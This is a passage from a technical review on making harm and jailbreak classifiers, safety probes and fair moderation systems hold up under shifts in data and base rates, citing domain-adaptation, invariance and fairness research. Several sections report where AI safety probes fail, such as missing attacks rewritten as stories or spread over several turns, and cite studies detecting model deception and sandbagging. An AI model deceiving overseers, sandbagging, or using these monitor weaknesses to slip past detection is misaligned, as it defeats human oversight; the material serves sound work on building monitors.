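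It would help to know whether DANN does better when every training dataset has the same proportion of harmful prompts. Reweighting can't equalize the proportions here, because AdvBench has no harmless prompts to upweight. That may be why balancing the classes within each dataset had no effect for Fomin but worked well for Tan and colleagues, whose sources all contained both labels.

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) describes training data that would allow a fairer test. The data uses 65 templates from three public benchmarks of hidden-instruction attacks. Each harmful request and a matching harmless one are inserted into the same ten templates. Half the examples in every template are harmful, so making the templates look alike to the probe wouldn't force it to make errors.

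### Finding directions that carry over

Projection deletes directions that identify the dataset. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, instead looked for directions to keep. They trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on other kinds of deception. Its AUROC was 0.706 on reports about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberately performing badly).

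They then used labels from the new dataset to choose about 15 of the 100 directions along which the training activations varied most, and limited the probe to those. The probe still learned its weights from the role-playing data alone, but AUROC rose to 0.929 and 0.832. The activations therefore contained the necessary information, but training on the role-playing labels had made the probe rely on the wrong directions.

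Choosing the directions without target labels is harder. Choosing those the original probe weighted most heavily gave no improvement. When a language model chose directions by reading examples of what each one represented, AUROC reached 0.881 on insider trading but only 0.662 on sandbagging. The study used one language model and one training dataset, so it shows that good directions can exist but doesn't show that engineers can reliably find them.

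David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, changed the activations by adding a short instruction after the user's message, asking the language model to classify it. Their probe used the activations at the end of the instruction. On unseen datasets, this raised average AUROC by up to about 4 points. Asking for a choice between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" or "benign". They scored every malicious dataset against the same pool of benign prompts, so no test set had only one label. The instruction improved how well the probe ranked prompts but did not recalibrate its scores.

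### Why a good ranking can come with a bad threshold

AUROC measures only ranking. It doesn't show where the threshold should be, and a threshold chosen on one dataset can fail badly on another.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained a probe on each of four language models and applied it unchanged to two successors of that model. He trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, such as one asking how to kill a Python process and another asking how to kill a person. AUROC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, so replacing the model did little harm to the probes' performance in these cases.

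Replacing the prompts had a much larger effect. On OR-Bench, a separate collection, AUROC for the original models was between 0.67 and 0.84, compared with 0.88 to 0.93 on XSTest. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. When Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

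That drop was due to a conditional shift, since toxic prompts in OR-Bench received lower scores than unsafe ones in XSTest. A different base rate can't cause such a drop, because label shift leaves the true positive rate unchanged. Some of the apparent errors may also be due to OR-Bench's labels, which came from its own moderation process.

In Tsatsos's experiment, the ranking got worse along with the threshold. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) gives a cleaner example, in which the ranking transferred to new domains but the threshold did not reliably do so. The probe's average AUROC was nearly as high on a new domain as on its training domain, and the AUROC was at least 0.79 for each of the 380 ordered pairs of 20 domains. But a threshold that gave a 5% false positive rate on one domain gave a median rate of 7% on the others, and 26% to 31% at the 95th percentile.

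Artificially clean test data can make this problem hard to see in advance. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) set thresholds for jailbreak detectors to flag 5% of harmless prompts from Dolly. On prompts from real users, one detector's false positive rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. Harmless prompts from real users scored higher than Dolly's, so more of them crossed the threshold. Thresholds set on one collection of real-user prompts worked better than the Dolly thresholds on another such collection. Even then, the detectors caught some kinds of attack much more reliably than others.

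A change in the base rate can still make a threshold unsuitable, even if both error rates stay the same. In *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), a probe calibrated on balanced data judges whether a video model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. Its accuracy averaged 23 points below the best threshold's when 13% to 29% of the test cases were positive, but less than one point below when half were. Adjusting the threshold with eight labelled videos closed most of the larger gap, but it reduced accuracy where the base rate hadn't changed.

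### What helped Google DeepMind's probes

Google DeepMind improved its probes by changing how they combined information from different tokens and by training them on varied data, not by invariance training. Training on long prompts took a lot of compute, so the researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that could exceed 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged |
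|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaging all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention, weighting tokens by relevance | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax with 20 parts, using each part's highest-scoring token | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Rolling attention, using the highest-scoring ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averaging scores over a long prompt dilutes a short attack. Taking the highest score avoids this, but a long harmless prompt has many more tokens that could score highly, which probably explains MultiMax's false alarms. The rolling probe averages over short windows before taking the highest score, so one unusual token has less influence. It did almost as well as the attention probe trained on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much to train as the same probe on short prompts.

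Other changes in the data remained difficult. The rolling probe missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as part of a story or scenario. It also missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns, even though its training data included such conversations. No probe was best on every test set.

Because attacks are rare in ordinary traffic, the researchers weighted false alarms on that traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks when choosing the threshold. The rolling probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and caught 91% of short attacks. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, only about 12% of the probe's flags would be correct. Google DeepMind therefore also tested a cascade, in which the probe decides clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a larger language model. Passing on about 8% of prompts gave a lower measured error than using the probe or the larger model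 alone, though the uncertainty ranges were wide.

### Covering the kinds of conversation a monitor will see

Varied training data helps only if it covers the kinds of input the monitor will receive. Checkervarty measured how much coverage matters by training probes on synthetic conversations for three tasks: recognizing high-stakes situations, detecting harmful replies, and checking whether a reply followed the user's instruction. Each task included four to six kinds of conversation. The high-stakes task, for instance, used medical records, doctor–patient dialogues, chatbot conversations and software tool calls.

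A probe typically got half of its eventual improvement on any one kind from only 7 to 11 synthetic examples of that kind. The tasks differed mainly in how much training a probe on one kind helped it with the others.

| Task | AUROC on other kinds, synthetic data | AUROC on other kinds, real data |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Following instructions | 0.80 | 0.59 |

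Half the examples of every kind were positive, so base rates can't explain these differences. Equal base rates remove one obstacle to generalization, but a probe may still need examples of each kind of conversation.

Checkervarty suggests measuring this before generating a large training set. An engineer lists the K kinds of conversation the monitor should cover, generates a small labelled set of each, and calculates T, the average AUROC of probes trained on one kind and tested on the others. A mixed training set then needs roughly

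R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as many examples as a set containing only the kind being tested. If T is 1, any kind can substitute for any other and R is 1. If T is 0.5, which is no better than guessing, R is K. For following instructions, with six kinds and a T of 0.80, the formula gives 3, while the measured figure was about 5. It is a rough guide to the amount of data, and it requires no access to live traffic.

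More data can also weaken shortcuts. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), larger training sets improved a probe's AUROC on held-out attacks and narrowed the gap between its training and held-out performance. Probes trained only on English also transferred well to Chinese, and vice versa. But these results, like Checkervarty's, measure ranking, so a company would still have to check the threshold on its own traffic.

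## What should be held invariant instead?

Because marginal alignment forces errors when base rates differ, researchers have proposed several other requirements, most of which leave room for the difference.

### Three kinds of invariance

Let R be an item's features, D its domain, Y its true label and f the classifier. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of".

| Requirement | In symbols | In words |
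|---|---|---|
| Marginal alignment | R ⊥ D | Features have the same distribution in every domain. |
| Class-conditional alignment | R ⊥ D, given Y | Harmful items have the same feature distribution in every domain, and so do harmless items. |
| Counterfactual invariance | f(X(d)) = f(X(d′)) | The classifier's output for an item stays the same if only the domain changes. |

X(d) is the item as it would look if it had come from domain d and nothing else had changed. Nobody observes both versions of a naturally occurring message, so engineers can't check counterfactual invariance directly. They can check the two kinds of alignment on samples, though class-conditional alignment requires labels from every domain.

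Class-conditional alignment gives a classifier the same true and false positive rates in both domains. Its flag rate in a domain is π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR, so the two flag rates differ by

q_S − q_T = (π_S − π_T)·(TPR − FPR)

In the running example, where 30% of training data and 2% of live traffic are harmful, a classifier with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05 flags 30.5% of training data and 6.7% of live traffic, a difference of 23.8 points. Based on these flag rates, the total error must be at least 0.28 − 0.238 = 0.042, compared with 0.28 under marginal alignment. A perfect classifier's flag rates differ by 28 points, so its minimum total error is zero. Class-conditional alignment therefore allows a perfect classifier whatever the base rates.

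Class-conditional alignment is less effective at removing shortcuts when each dataset has only one label, as many of Fomin's did. AdvBench contains no harmless prompts to match with Dolly's, so it would be compared only with other malicious datasets. Alignment would therefore not remove any formatting that all the malicious datasets shared.

### Does the label shape the text, or the text the label?

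In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) studied counterfactually invariant classifiers, whose predictions stay the same when an attribute that shouldn't affect them changes. An example is the sentiment of a review when the task is to identify the product. They concluded that how such a classifier behaves on ordinary data depends on the causal relationship between label and text.

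Suppose the label shapes the text. For example, a scammer decides to defraud someone and then writes the message, while the platform influences its formatting. A classifier that ignores formatting relies only on parts of the message that the platform didn't affect. Among scams, those parts have the same distribution on every platform, so the classifier's outputs are independent of the platform *given the label*, which is the class-conditional requirement.

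Now suppose the text determines the label. Veitch and colleagues give the example of predicting whether shoppers will vote a review helpful. If book buyers write more positive reviews and also click "helpful" more readily, sentiment and helpfulness are correlated even if positive wording doesn't make a review more helpful. A classifier that ignores sentiment should then give the same distribution of outputs for positive and negative reviews, which is the marginal requirement. The class-conditional requirement would be wrong here because negative reviews with many votes probably earned them without generous book buyers, so among helpful reviews the negative ones tend to be better written.

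The exception is when the text determines the label, but the attribute and the label are associated only because of how the sample was selected. The class-conditional requirement then applies again, provided the attribute has no real bearing on the label.

Veitch and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning BERT on Amazon reviews with a penalty for violating one requirement or the other. In one task, the model predicted whether a product was clothing, a property that shapes what reviewers write. They then swapped positive and negative adjectives in the reviews. The class-conditional penalty made predictions less sensitive to the swaps than ordinary training did, while the marginal penalty made them more sensitive. When the model predicted helpfulness, the marginal penalty gave the best accuracy after the link between sentiment and helpfulness changed. The classes were balanced in these experiments,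 so choosing the wrong requirement can do harm even without class imbalance.

### Which case is moderation?

One way to tell the two cases apart is to ask whether the label could change while the text stayed the same. If a company rewrites its hate-speech policy, annotators will relabel old posts whose words haven't changed, so for most toxicity datasets the text determines the label. For scams, the intention comes before the text, as it does in synthetic data, where engineers tell a language model to write a harmful or harmless conversation.

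For text that annotators judge against a policy, the right requirement depends on why the base rates differ:

- **The team sampled more harmful items from one source.** This is selection, so class-conditional alignment is appropriate. Real sampling rarely fits exactly, because active learning and keyword searches select items by their wording as well as their label.
- **Annotators applied a stricter standard to one source.** The same text then has different labels in different places, for reasons outside the text. This resembles the helpfulness example and favours marginal alignment. The errors that marginal alignment forces are ones that no classifier could avoid without knowing the source.
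- **Users of one platform really do write more abuse.** The platform then affects the content that makes a post harmful, and strict counterfactual invariance to the platform would be a mistake. A classifier would have to ignore every part of a message that the platform influences, including the threats.

Veitch and colleagues recognize the last problem. They warn against treating the domain itself as the attribute and prove that a counterfactually invariant classifier can discard information useful in every domain. A narrower attribute, such as email headers or hashtags, is safer.

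Class-conditional alignment seems the best default when one platform has more of the same abuse, or when a team has enriched its training data with harmful items. However, the guarantee that the best counterfactually invariant classifier will still be the best of its kind in a new domain assumes that the overall base rate hasn't changed. Tan and colleagues make the same assumption when they extend the theory to mixed data sources. The guarantee therefore covers a change in which platform the harmful items come from, but not a fall in their overall share from 30% to 2%.

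### Generalized label shift

Tachet des Combes and colleagues built a training method around class-conditional alignment. Ordinary label shift requires harmful messages to look the same in both domains. Their weaker assumption, generalized label shift, requires only that the *features* of harmful messages have the same distribution, and likewise for harmless ones:

p_S(R | Y = y) = p_T(R | Y = y) for every label y

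Under this assumption, a scam email and a scam chat message can look quite different as long as the extractor gives them similar features. The assumption doesn't guarantee useful features, since an extractor that outputs the same number for every input also satisfies it.

If it holds, the source and target errors add up to at most twice the classifier's highest per-class error rate in the source. With two classes, this follows because the error rate in each domain is π·(miss rate) + (1 − π)·FPR, a weighted average of two rates that are the same in both domains, so it can't exceed the larger one. In the running example, the miss rate is 0.10 and the FPR is 0.05, so the ceiling is 0.20, and the actual sum is 0.116. Like the earlier bounds, this one limits overall error but not precision.

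Enforcing the assumption directly would require target labels. Tachet des Combes and colleagues avoid this by weighting the source classes. Each source item gets the weight

w_y = p_T(Y = y) / p_S(Y = y)

Here each harmful training item gets a weight of 0.02/0.30 = 1/15, and each harmless one gets 0.98/0.70 = 1.4. The weighted training data is 2% harmful, like live traffic, so the features of the two can match without forcing errors. If the features also separate the classes perfectly, with each class in the same regions of feature space in both domains, this match implies generalized label shift.

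### Estimating the weights

The company doesn't know that 2% of live traffic is harmful, but it can estimate the weights from the classifier's confusion matrix on the training data:

| Share of training data | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 27% | 3.5% |
| Not flagged | 3% | 66.5% |

Under generalized label shift, multiplying each column by its class weight and adding across a row gives the corresponding share of live traffic. The classifier flags 6.7% of live traffic and passes 93.3%, so

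0.27·w₁ + 0.035·w₀ = 0.067

0.03·w₁ + 0.665·w₀ = 0.933

The solution is w₁ = 1/15 and w₀ = 1.4, which are the correct weights. With small samples, solving these equations exactly can produce extreme or negative values, so the method instead uses the best-fitting nonnegative weights that average to 1 over the source data.

Training then works like this:

1. Set both weights to 1, so the first pass through the data uses the ordinary adversarial loss.
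2. During each pass, record the classifier's predictions on source items of each class and on target items.
3. At the end of the pass, estimate new weights and average them with the old ones.
4. Use the result in the adversarial loss for the next pass.

If d(R) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an item came from the source, the weighted loss is

L_d = average over source items of [−w_y·log d(R)] + average over target items of [−log(1 − d(R))]

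The only change from DANN's discriminator loss is the factor w_y. The method also reweights the label loss so that every class counts equally.

### Results against plain DANN

Tachet des Combes and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, first with the original datasets and then after removing 70% of the source images from half the classes. The table shows target accuracy when they used the true class weights and changed one loss at a time.

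| Method | Original digits | Altered class mix |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| DANN | 93.2% | 83.2% |
| DANN with weighted label loss | 93.3% | 84.5% |
| DANN with weighted adversarial loss | 95.3% | 94.4% |

The digit experiments of Zhao and colleagues lacked this test. Altering the class mix lowered DANN's score by 10 points, and correcting the mix in the adversarial loss alone recovered all 10. Reweighting the label loss recovered little. This is strong evidence that aligning mismatched proportions caused the drop. DANN still did better than no adaptation on the altered digits because it also removed real differences in how the digits looked.

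With estimated weights, the full method scored 9.3 points higher than DANN on the altered digits. On 100 further digit tasks with various class mixes, it beat DANN every time, by an average of 6.6 points, and the gains grew with the difference in label proportions. On an altered set of everyday-object images, accuracy was 51.3% without adaptation, 51.8% with DANN, 57.6% with estimated weights and 60.9% with true weights. These figures all come from the training pass with the best target accuracy, which a company without target labels couldn't identify.

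The weights also improve CDAN, the variant of DANN whose discriminator also uses the classifier's predictions. CDAN makes one copy of the features for each class and multiplies it by the predicted probability of that class. If a message is predicted to be harmful with 90% probability, the discriminator receives 0.9 times its features in the "harmful" copy and 0.1 times its features in the "harmless" copy. It therefore mostly compares items predicted to be harmful with one another. This resembles class-conditional alignment, but without class weights CDAN still pushes the predicted class proportions to match. Adding estimated weights raised its accuracy on the altered digits from 88.2% to 93.2%.

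When every source has labels, the discriminator can use the true labels instead of predictions. Even so, that version of DANN did worse than ordinary training on Tan and colleagues' hate-speech data.

### When wrong guesses confirm themselves

The weight estimates come from the classifier they help to train. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that the estimates settle once training has succeeded, but the estimates may settle on the wrong values. Suppose the current weights imply that 10% of live traffic is harmful. If training aligns the features accordingly and the classifier makes no errors on the source, it will flag 10% of live traffic. With no source errors to correct for, the next estimate will again be 10%. In the digit experiments, the estimates improved steadily but never quite reached the true weights.

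A change in how harmless messages look can also distort the estimate. If the false positive rate on live traffic were 8% instead of 5%, the company's classifier would flag 9.6% of it, and the equations would put the harmful share at 5.5%. If the rate were 2%, the classifier would flag only 3.8%, which is less than the 5% expected even if no traffic were harmful. The best-fitting weight for harmful items would then be zero, so the adversarial loss would compare live traffic with harmless training data only and would train the extractor to make real abuse look harmless.

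This danger is greatest when harm is rare. The theorem that links successful adaptation to generalized label shift divides each error by the smallest class share in the target, so at a 2% base rate it multiplies every error by 50. In the running example, the theorem would still hold even if the features of harmful items had nothing in common across domains.

### Relaxed alignment

Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, avoid estimating class weights. They require only that no features be much commoner in the target than in the source:

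p_T(R) / p_S(R) ≤ 1 + β for all features R

With β = 0 this is ordinary marginal alignment. A larger β lets the distributions differ, as long as the source still covers the target. The limit applies in one direction, so features can be common in the source and rare in the target.

A perfect classifier is possible only if 1 + β is at least as large as both π_T/π_S and (1 − π_T)/(1 − π_S). In the running example these ratios are 0.067 and 1.4, so β must be at least 0.4. If the shift is reversed, from a source that is 2% harmful to a target that is 30% harmful, the ratios are 15 and 0.71, and β must be at least 14. Wu and colleagues' guarantee multiplies the source error by 1 + β before adding terms for imperfect alignment and separation, so moving to a population where harm is more common requires a much larger β and gives a much weaker guarantee.

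In one version of the method, the algorithm sorts the source items in each batch by how similar the discriminator scores them to target items, then drops the least similar fraction, β/(1 + β), from the adversarial loss. At β = 0.4, it drops 28.6% of them. If all the dropped items are harmful, harmful items fall from 30% of the batch to 2% of what remains, which is the correction the company needs.

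However, the sorting doesn't guarantee that the dropped items will be harmful. With β = 0.4 and a classifier that flags 30% of the source, the limit allows any flag rate on live traffic from 2% to 42%. That range includes both the correct rate and the 30% that marginal alignment would force.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on digits, using a balanced source and a target that contained only half the digits. That doubles the share of each remaining digit, so β must be at least 1. The table gives target accuracy for the sorting version with β = 4.

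| Transfer | Digits in target | No adaptation | DANN | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → USPS | 0–4 | 74.3% | 50.0% | 81.0% |
| MNIST → USPS | 5–9 | 59.5% | 28.2% | 60.8% |
| MNIST → USPS | All | 66.7% | 78.5% | 82.0% |
| USPS → MNIST | 0–4 | 69.4% | 57.6% | 83.5% |
| USPS → MNIST | 5–9 | 30.3% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| USPS → MNIST | All | 49.4% | 81.9% | 75.6% |

Relaxing the limit helped whenever the class mix changed, sometimes beating DANN by more than 30 points. But it could hurt accuracy when the mix stayed the same. Another version with β = 4 reached 58.5% on the last transfer, compared with DANN's 81.9%.

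To guarantee good results, Wu and colleagues also assume that every cluster of target items is connected to source items with the same label. If the source contains small and medium-sized dogs and the target contains medium-sized and large ones, the medium-sized dogs connect the two. A smooth extractor can't easily move the large dogs to the cat region without separating them from the medium-sized dogs. Familiar insults with new spellings may be similarly connected to labelled abuse. Coded abuse made of innocent words probably isn't, because its nearest neighbours are harmless messages.

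### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, keeps the *relationship* between features and labels the same. It needs labelled data from several sources, called environments. The extractor should produce features for which one final classifier is best in every environment. If a cue such as the mention of a religion predicts toxicity strongly on one forum and weakly on another, no single weight for it is best on both, so the extractor should drop it.

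The usual version adds a penalty to ordinary training:

minimize, over all environments e, the sum of loss_e + λ·‖gradient of loss_e with respect to the final classifier‖²

The gradient measures how much a small change to the final classifier would alter the loss in that environment. It is zero when the classifier is already the best one there.

Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, tried IRM on CivilComments. In their two training environments, 80% and 90% of comments that mentioned a particular group were toxic, but in the test environment only 10% were. In every environment, half of all comments were toxic and half mentioned the group. They trained logistic regression on sentence embeddings with and without the IRM penalty.

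| Group mentioned | Ordinary, training mix | IRM, training mix | Ordinary, reversed mix | IRM, reversed mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85.3% | 80.6% | 48.2% | 58.1% |
| Muslim | 84.7% | 81.1% | 48.6% | 57.0% |
| LGBTQ | 84.4% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 60.5% |
| Neurodiverse | 83.0% | 80.3% | 63.0% | 62.5% |

IRM improved accuracy on the reversed mix for three of the four groups, but accuracy remained far below the 80% that Adragna and colleagues estimated for a classifier that ignored the group. Adragna and colleagues also chose the training settings partly by accuracy on the test environment, which a company couldn't do before deployment. Under the stricter protocol of Tan and colleagues, IRM did no better on hate speech than ordinary training.

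IRM may have relied on comment length. When Adragna and colleagues represented each comment by the *sum* of its word vectors, which grows with length, IRM reached 62.3% on the reversed mix. With the *average* of the same vectors, it fell to 50%, no better than chance. Length may not be the whole explanation, because averaging also makes the inputs smaller, and training penalized the large weights needed to compensate. But if IRM did rely on length, the classifier would probably do badly on a platform that limits the length of posts. IRM's objective did not discourage using length, because its relationship with toxicity was stable across both training environments.

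More varied environments would help, but IRM may need many of them. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a model in which some features have a fixed relationship with the label and others vary by environment. With a linear extractor, IRM finds the right features only if there are more environments than dimensions of varying features. With fewer, a classifier that uses only the varying features can have a lower training loss than the best invariant one. For more flexible extractors, they construct a classifier that nearly satisfies IRM and behaves like the invariant one in training, but relies on the varying features in a sufficiently different environment. If the correlations reverse, its accuracy falls almost to zero.

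Invariant classifiers may not all be equally good choices. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives an example in which IRM selects the invariant classifier with the lower training loss, although another has a lower worst-case loss in new environments.

IRM also has a problem when base rates change, which none of these experiments tested. It requires a given set of features to imply the same probability of harm everywhere, but under pure label shift that probability changes with the base rate. Features that describe harm equally well in both domains therefore violate IRM's requirement, unless they determine every label with certainty. Adragna and colleagues balanced toxic and non-toxic comments in every environment, and the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues has a fixed base rate, so this conflict does not arise in either.

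### What an adversary removes and what it leaves

Choosing the right requirement doesn't ensure that training will satisfy it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, studied methods that train a second classifier to detect an unwanted concept and then remove whatever that classifier uses. DANN's discriminator is one such classifier, and the concept it detects is the domain. Fomin's projection, which deleted directions that identified the dataset, also relied on one.

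Suppose each message has a harm score h and a style score s, and style alone identifies the platform perfectly. Kumar and colleagues prove that a platform detector can still give weight to h, even though s is enough. Common training methods favour a wide margin, a large distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. If h also predicts the platform for those examples, using it widens the margin.

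The consequences for projection are easy to calculate. If the detector uses the direction 0.6h + 0.8s, removing that direction changes the harm score to

h′ = 0.64h − 0.48s

A message with h = 1 scores 0.64 if s = 0 but −0.32 if s = 2, so a harm classifier that used to ignore style now depends on it. Repeated projections can eventually remove all the information, including the information about harm.

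Kumar and colleagues confirmed this with classifiers that they had trained not to use the concept, which a good removal method should therefore have left unchanged. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradicted each other, and the concept was the presence of negation words. Repeated projection reduced this classifier to random guessing whenever the concept and the label were correlated. Stopping early wasn't safe either, because on synthetic text, changing the concept shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points when accuracy began to drop.

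Adversarial training tended not to remove the concept. It reduced the classifier's reliance on negation words but didn't eliminate it, and it made no significant difference on two Twitter tasks where the concept was the author's gender or race. It also caused a classifier that had ignored negation to start using it. The theorems assume fixed features and linear classifiers, but these experiments didn't.

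The discriminator's accuracy is a poor guide to whether removal has worked. In the running example, features that reveal harm perfectly and nothing else still allow 64% accuracy. An engineer who sees 64% cannot tell whether the discriminator is using harm, leftover formatting or both. Correct class weights would lower the accuracy from harm alone to 50%, but the engineer would first have to know the weights.

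Kumar and colleagues recommend testing any removal method on a classifier known to ignore the concept, to check that the method does no damage. As an alternative to removal, they suggest training the classifier to treat matched pairs of texts alike. Someone makes each pair by changing the concept in a text while leaving the text's meaning intact. Both versions have the same label, as with UniGuard's matched formats, so treating them alike doesn't force the classifier to make errors.

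The method can only protect against changes that someone knows how to make. A team can easily remove the headers from an Enron email. But to rewrite one forum's coded abuse the way another forum would phrase it, the team has to know both codes, and if it knows them, it could label the abuse directly.

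## What does alignment do to user groups with different rates of harm?

A platform's user groups, such as speakers of different dialects, are domains too. A team can train a harm classifier's features so that a discriminator can't predict a user's group from them, just as it would to remove information about the dataset. Fairness researchers call the result a fair representation. The aim is equal treatment rather than transfer to new data, but the arithmetic is the same. It matters more here because both groups are live users, and errors on either one do harm.

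### Equal flag rates

When features are perfectly aligned, the classifier flags the same share of each group's messages, a property called demographic parity. By Zhao and Gordon's bound, the two groups' error rates then add up to at least the difference between their base rates, so at least one group's error rate is half that difference or more.

Suppose 1% of messages from group A and 5% of messages from group B are harmful, and each group sends 10,000 messages. The table shows the best results any classifier could achieve while flagging both groups at the same rate.

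| Flag rate in both groups | Harmless messages flagged in A | Precision in A | Harmful messages missed in B | Recall in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 100% | 400 | 20% |
| 3% | 200 | 33% | 200 | 60% |
| 5% | 400 | 20% | 0 | 100% |

The classifier makes at least 400 mistakes at every flag rate, and the team can only choose who suffers from them. If members of B mostly write to one another, a low flag rate leaves B itself less protected.

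The overall error rate can hide this. Zhao and Gordon point out that their bound weights both groups equally, however small one of them is. If B sent only 2% of the platform's messages, missing 80% of the harm in B would add 0.08 percentage points to the overall error rate.

They also prove a result in favour of alignment. If the labels contain little noise and the best decision rule is nearly the same for both groups, aligned features give the groups similar error rates, a property called accuracy parity. This is of limited use in moderation because it doesn't distinguish needless flags from missed abuse. At a 3% flag rate in the example, both groups have an error rate of 2%, but all of A's errors are needless flags and all of B's are missed abuse.

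### An experiment on census data

Zhao and Gordon tested the trade-off on the Adult dataset, from the 1994 US census. A neural network predicted whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, while an adversary tried to identify the person's sex from the network's last hidden layer. In the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned that much, a difference of 0.197. Subtracting the difference in positive-prediction rates between men and women from 0.197 gives a lower bound on the sum of their error rates.

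| Weight on the adversary | Difference in positive-prediction rates | Lower bound on summed errors | Actual summed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 0.008 | 0.275 |
| 0.1 | 0.190 | 0.007 | 0.278 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.084 | 0.286 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.165 | 0.295 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.169 | 0.360 |

The errors rose with the weight, as Zhao and Gordon expected, but didn't closely follow the bound. Raising the weight from zero to 5 raised the bound by 0.157 and the actual errors by only 0.020. The original network already made so many mistakes that it could equalize its predictions with few additional errors. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 then added 0.065 to the errors while barely changing the difference in prediction rates. Most of that last increase therefore seems to be damage from the adversarial training rather than errors required for parity. The difference between men's and women's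 error rates hardly moved, from 0.115 without an adversary to 0.112 at the highest weight, so the promised accuracy parity didn't appear either.

In the 2022 journal version, Zhao and Gordon construct an algorithm that achieves demographic parity with the lowest possible error, given the best unconstrained classifier for each group. So in principle, a team that wants equal flag rates doesn't need an adversary.

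### Equal error rates and equal calibration

Demographic parity suits decisions such as hiring, where the law may require equal proportions. It is hard to see why a moderation team would want it if one group really does send more abuse. Two other definitions of fairness allow the flag rates to differ:

- **Equalised odds** requires the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in every group. A harmless message then has the same chance of a wrongful flag whoever wrote it. Class-conditional alignment aims at this.
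- **Calibration** requires a score to mean the same thing in every group. Among messages that score 0.8, 80% should be harmful in A and 80% in B.

If the groups differ only by label shift, any fixed classifier with a single threshold satisfies equalised odds without special training. But its flags will be less reliable in the group with less harm. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, rearranged the formula for precision to show why:

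FPR = π/(1 − π) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR

If a classifier has the same precision and true positive rate in two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates must differ. In the example, the odds of harm are 1:99 in A and 1:19 in B, so the false positive rate in B must be 5.2 times the rate in A. The table compares the two requirements for a classifier that catches 80% of the harm in both groups.

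| Requirement | Group | Harmful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | A | 80 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 1.0% | 45% |
| Equal error rates | B | 400 of 500 | 95 of 9,500 | 1.0% | 81% |
| Equal precision | A | 80 of 100 | 19 of 9,900 | 0.19% | 81% |
| Equal precision | B | 400 of 500 | 95 of 9,500 | 1.0% | 81% |

Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. The score's developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups (equal precision). Both claims were correct. In the Florida data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equal precision made unequal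 error rates unavoidable. Keeping equal precision while also equalizing the false positive rates would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended. Chouldechova thought giving up equal precision might be best in at least some cases.

Choosing a different threshold doesn't remove the conflict, because the conflict is in the scores themselves. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that scores can meet three conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The conditions are calibration in each group, the same average score for harmful items in both groups, and the same average score for harmless items in both groups.

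A short calculation shows why. Let y be the average score of harmful items and x the average score of harmless ones. In a calibrated group the scores average to the base rate, so

π = π·y + (1 − π)·x, which gives x = (1 − y)·π/(1 − π)

If x and y are the same in both groups but π is not, the equation can hold in both only when y = 1 and x = 0, which are the scores of a perfect classifier. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the three conditions can hold approximately only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

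A moderation team therefore has to choose between equal false positive rates and calibration. If the classifier removes messages automatically, equal false positive rates seem better because they protect harmless users in both groups equally. If it sends messages to human reviewers, calibration may matter more, since reviewers need to know what a score means. Marginal alignment generally provides neither. At the 3% flag rate in the first example, the aligned classifier wrongly flags 2% of A's harmless messages and none of B's. It catches all of A's harmful messages but only 60% of B's.

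### When the labels are wrong

Everything so far assumes that the labels are correct. The best argument for alignment is that they may not be.

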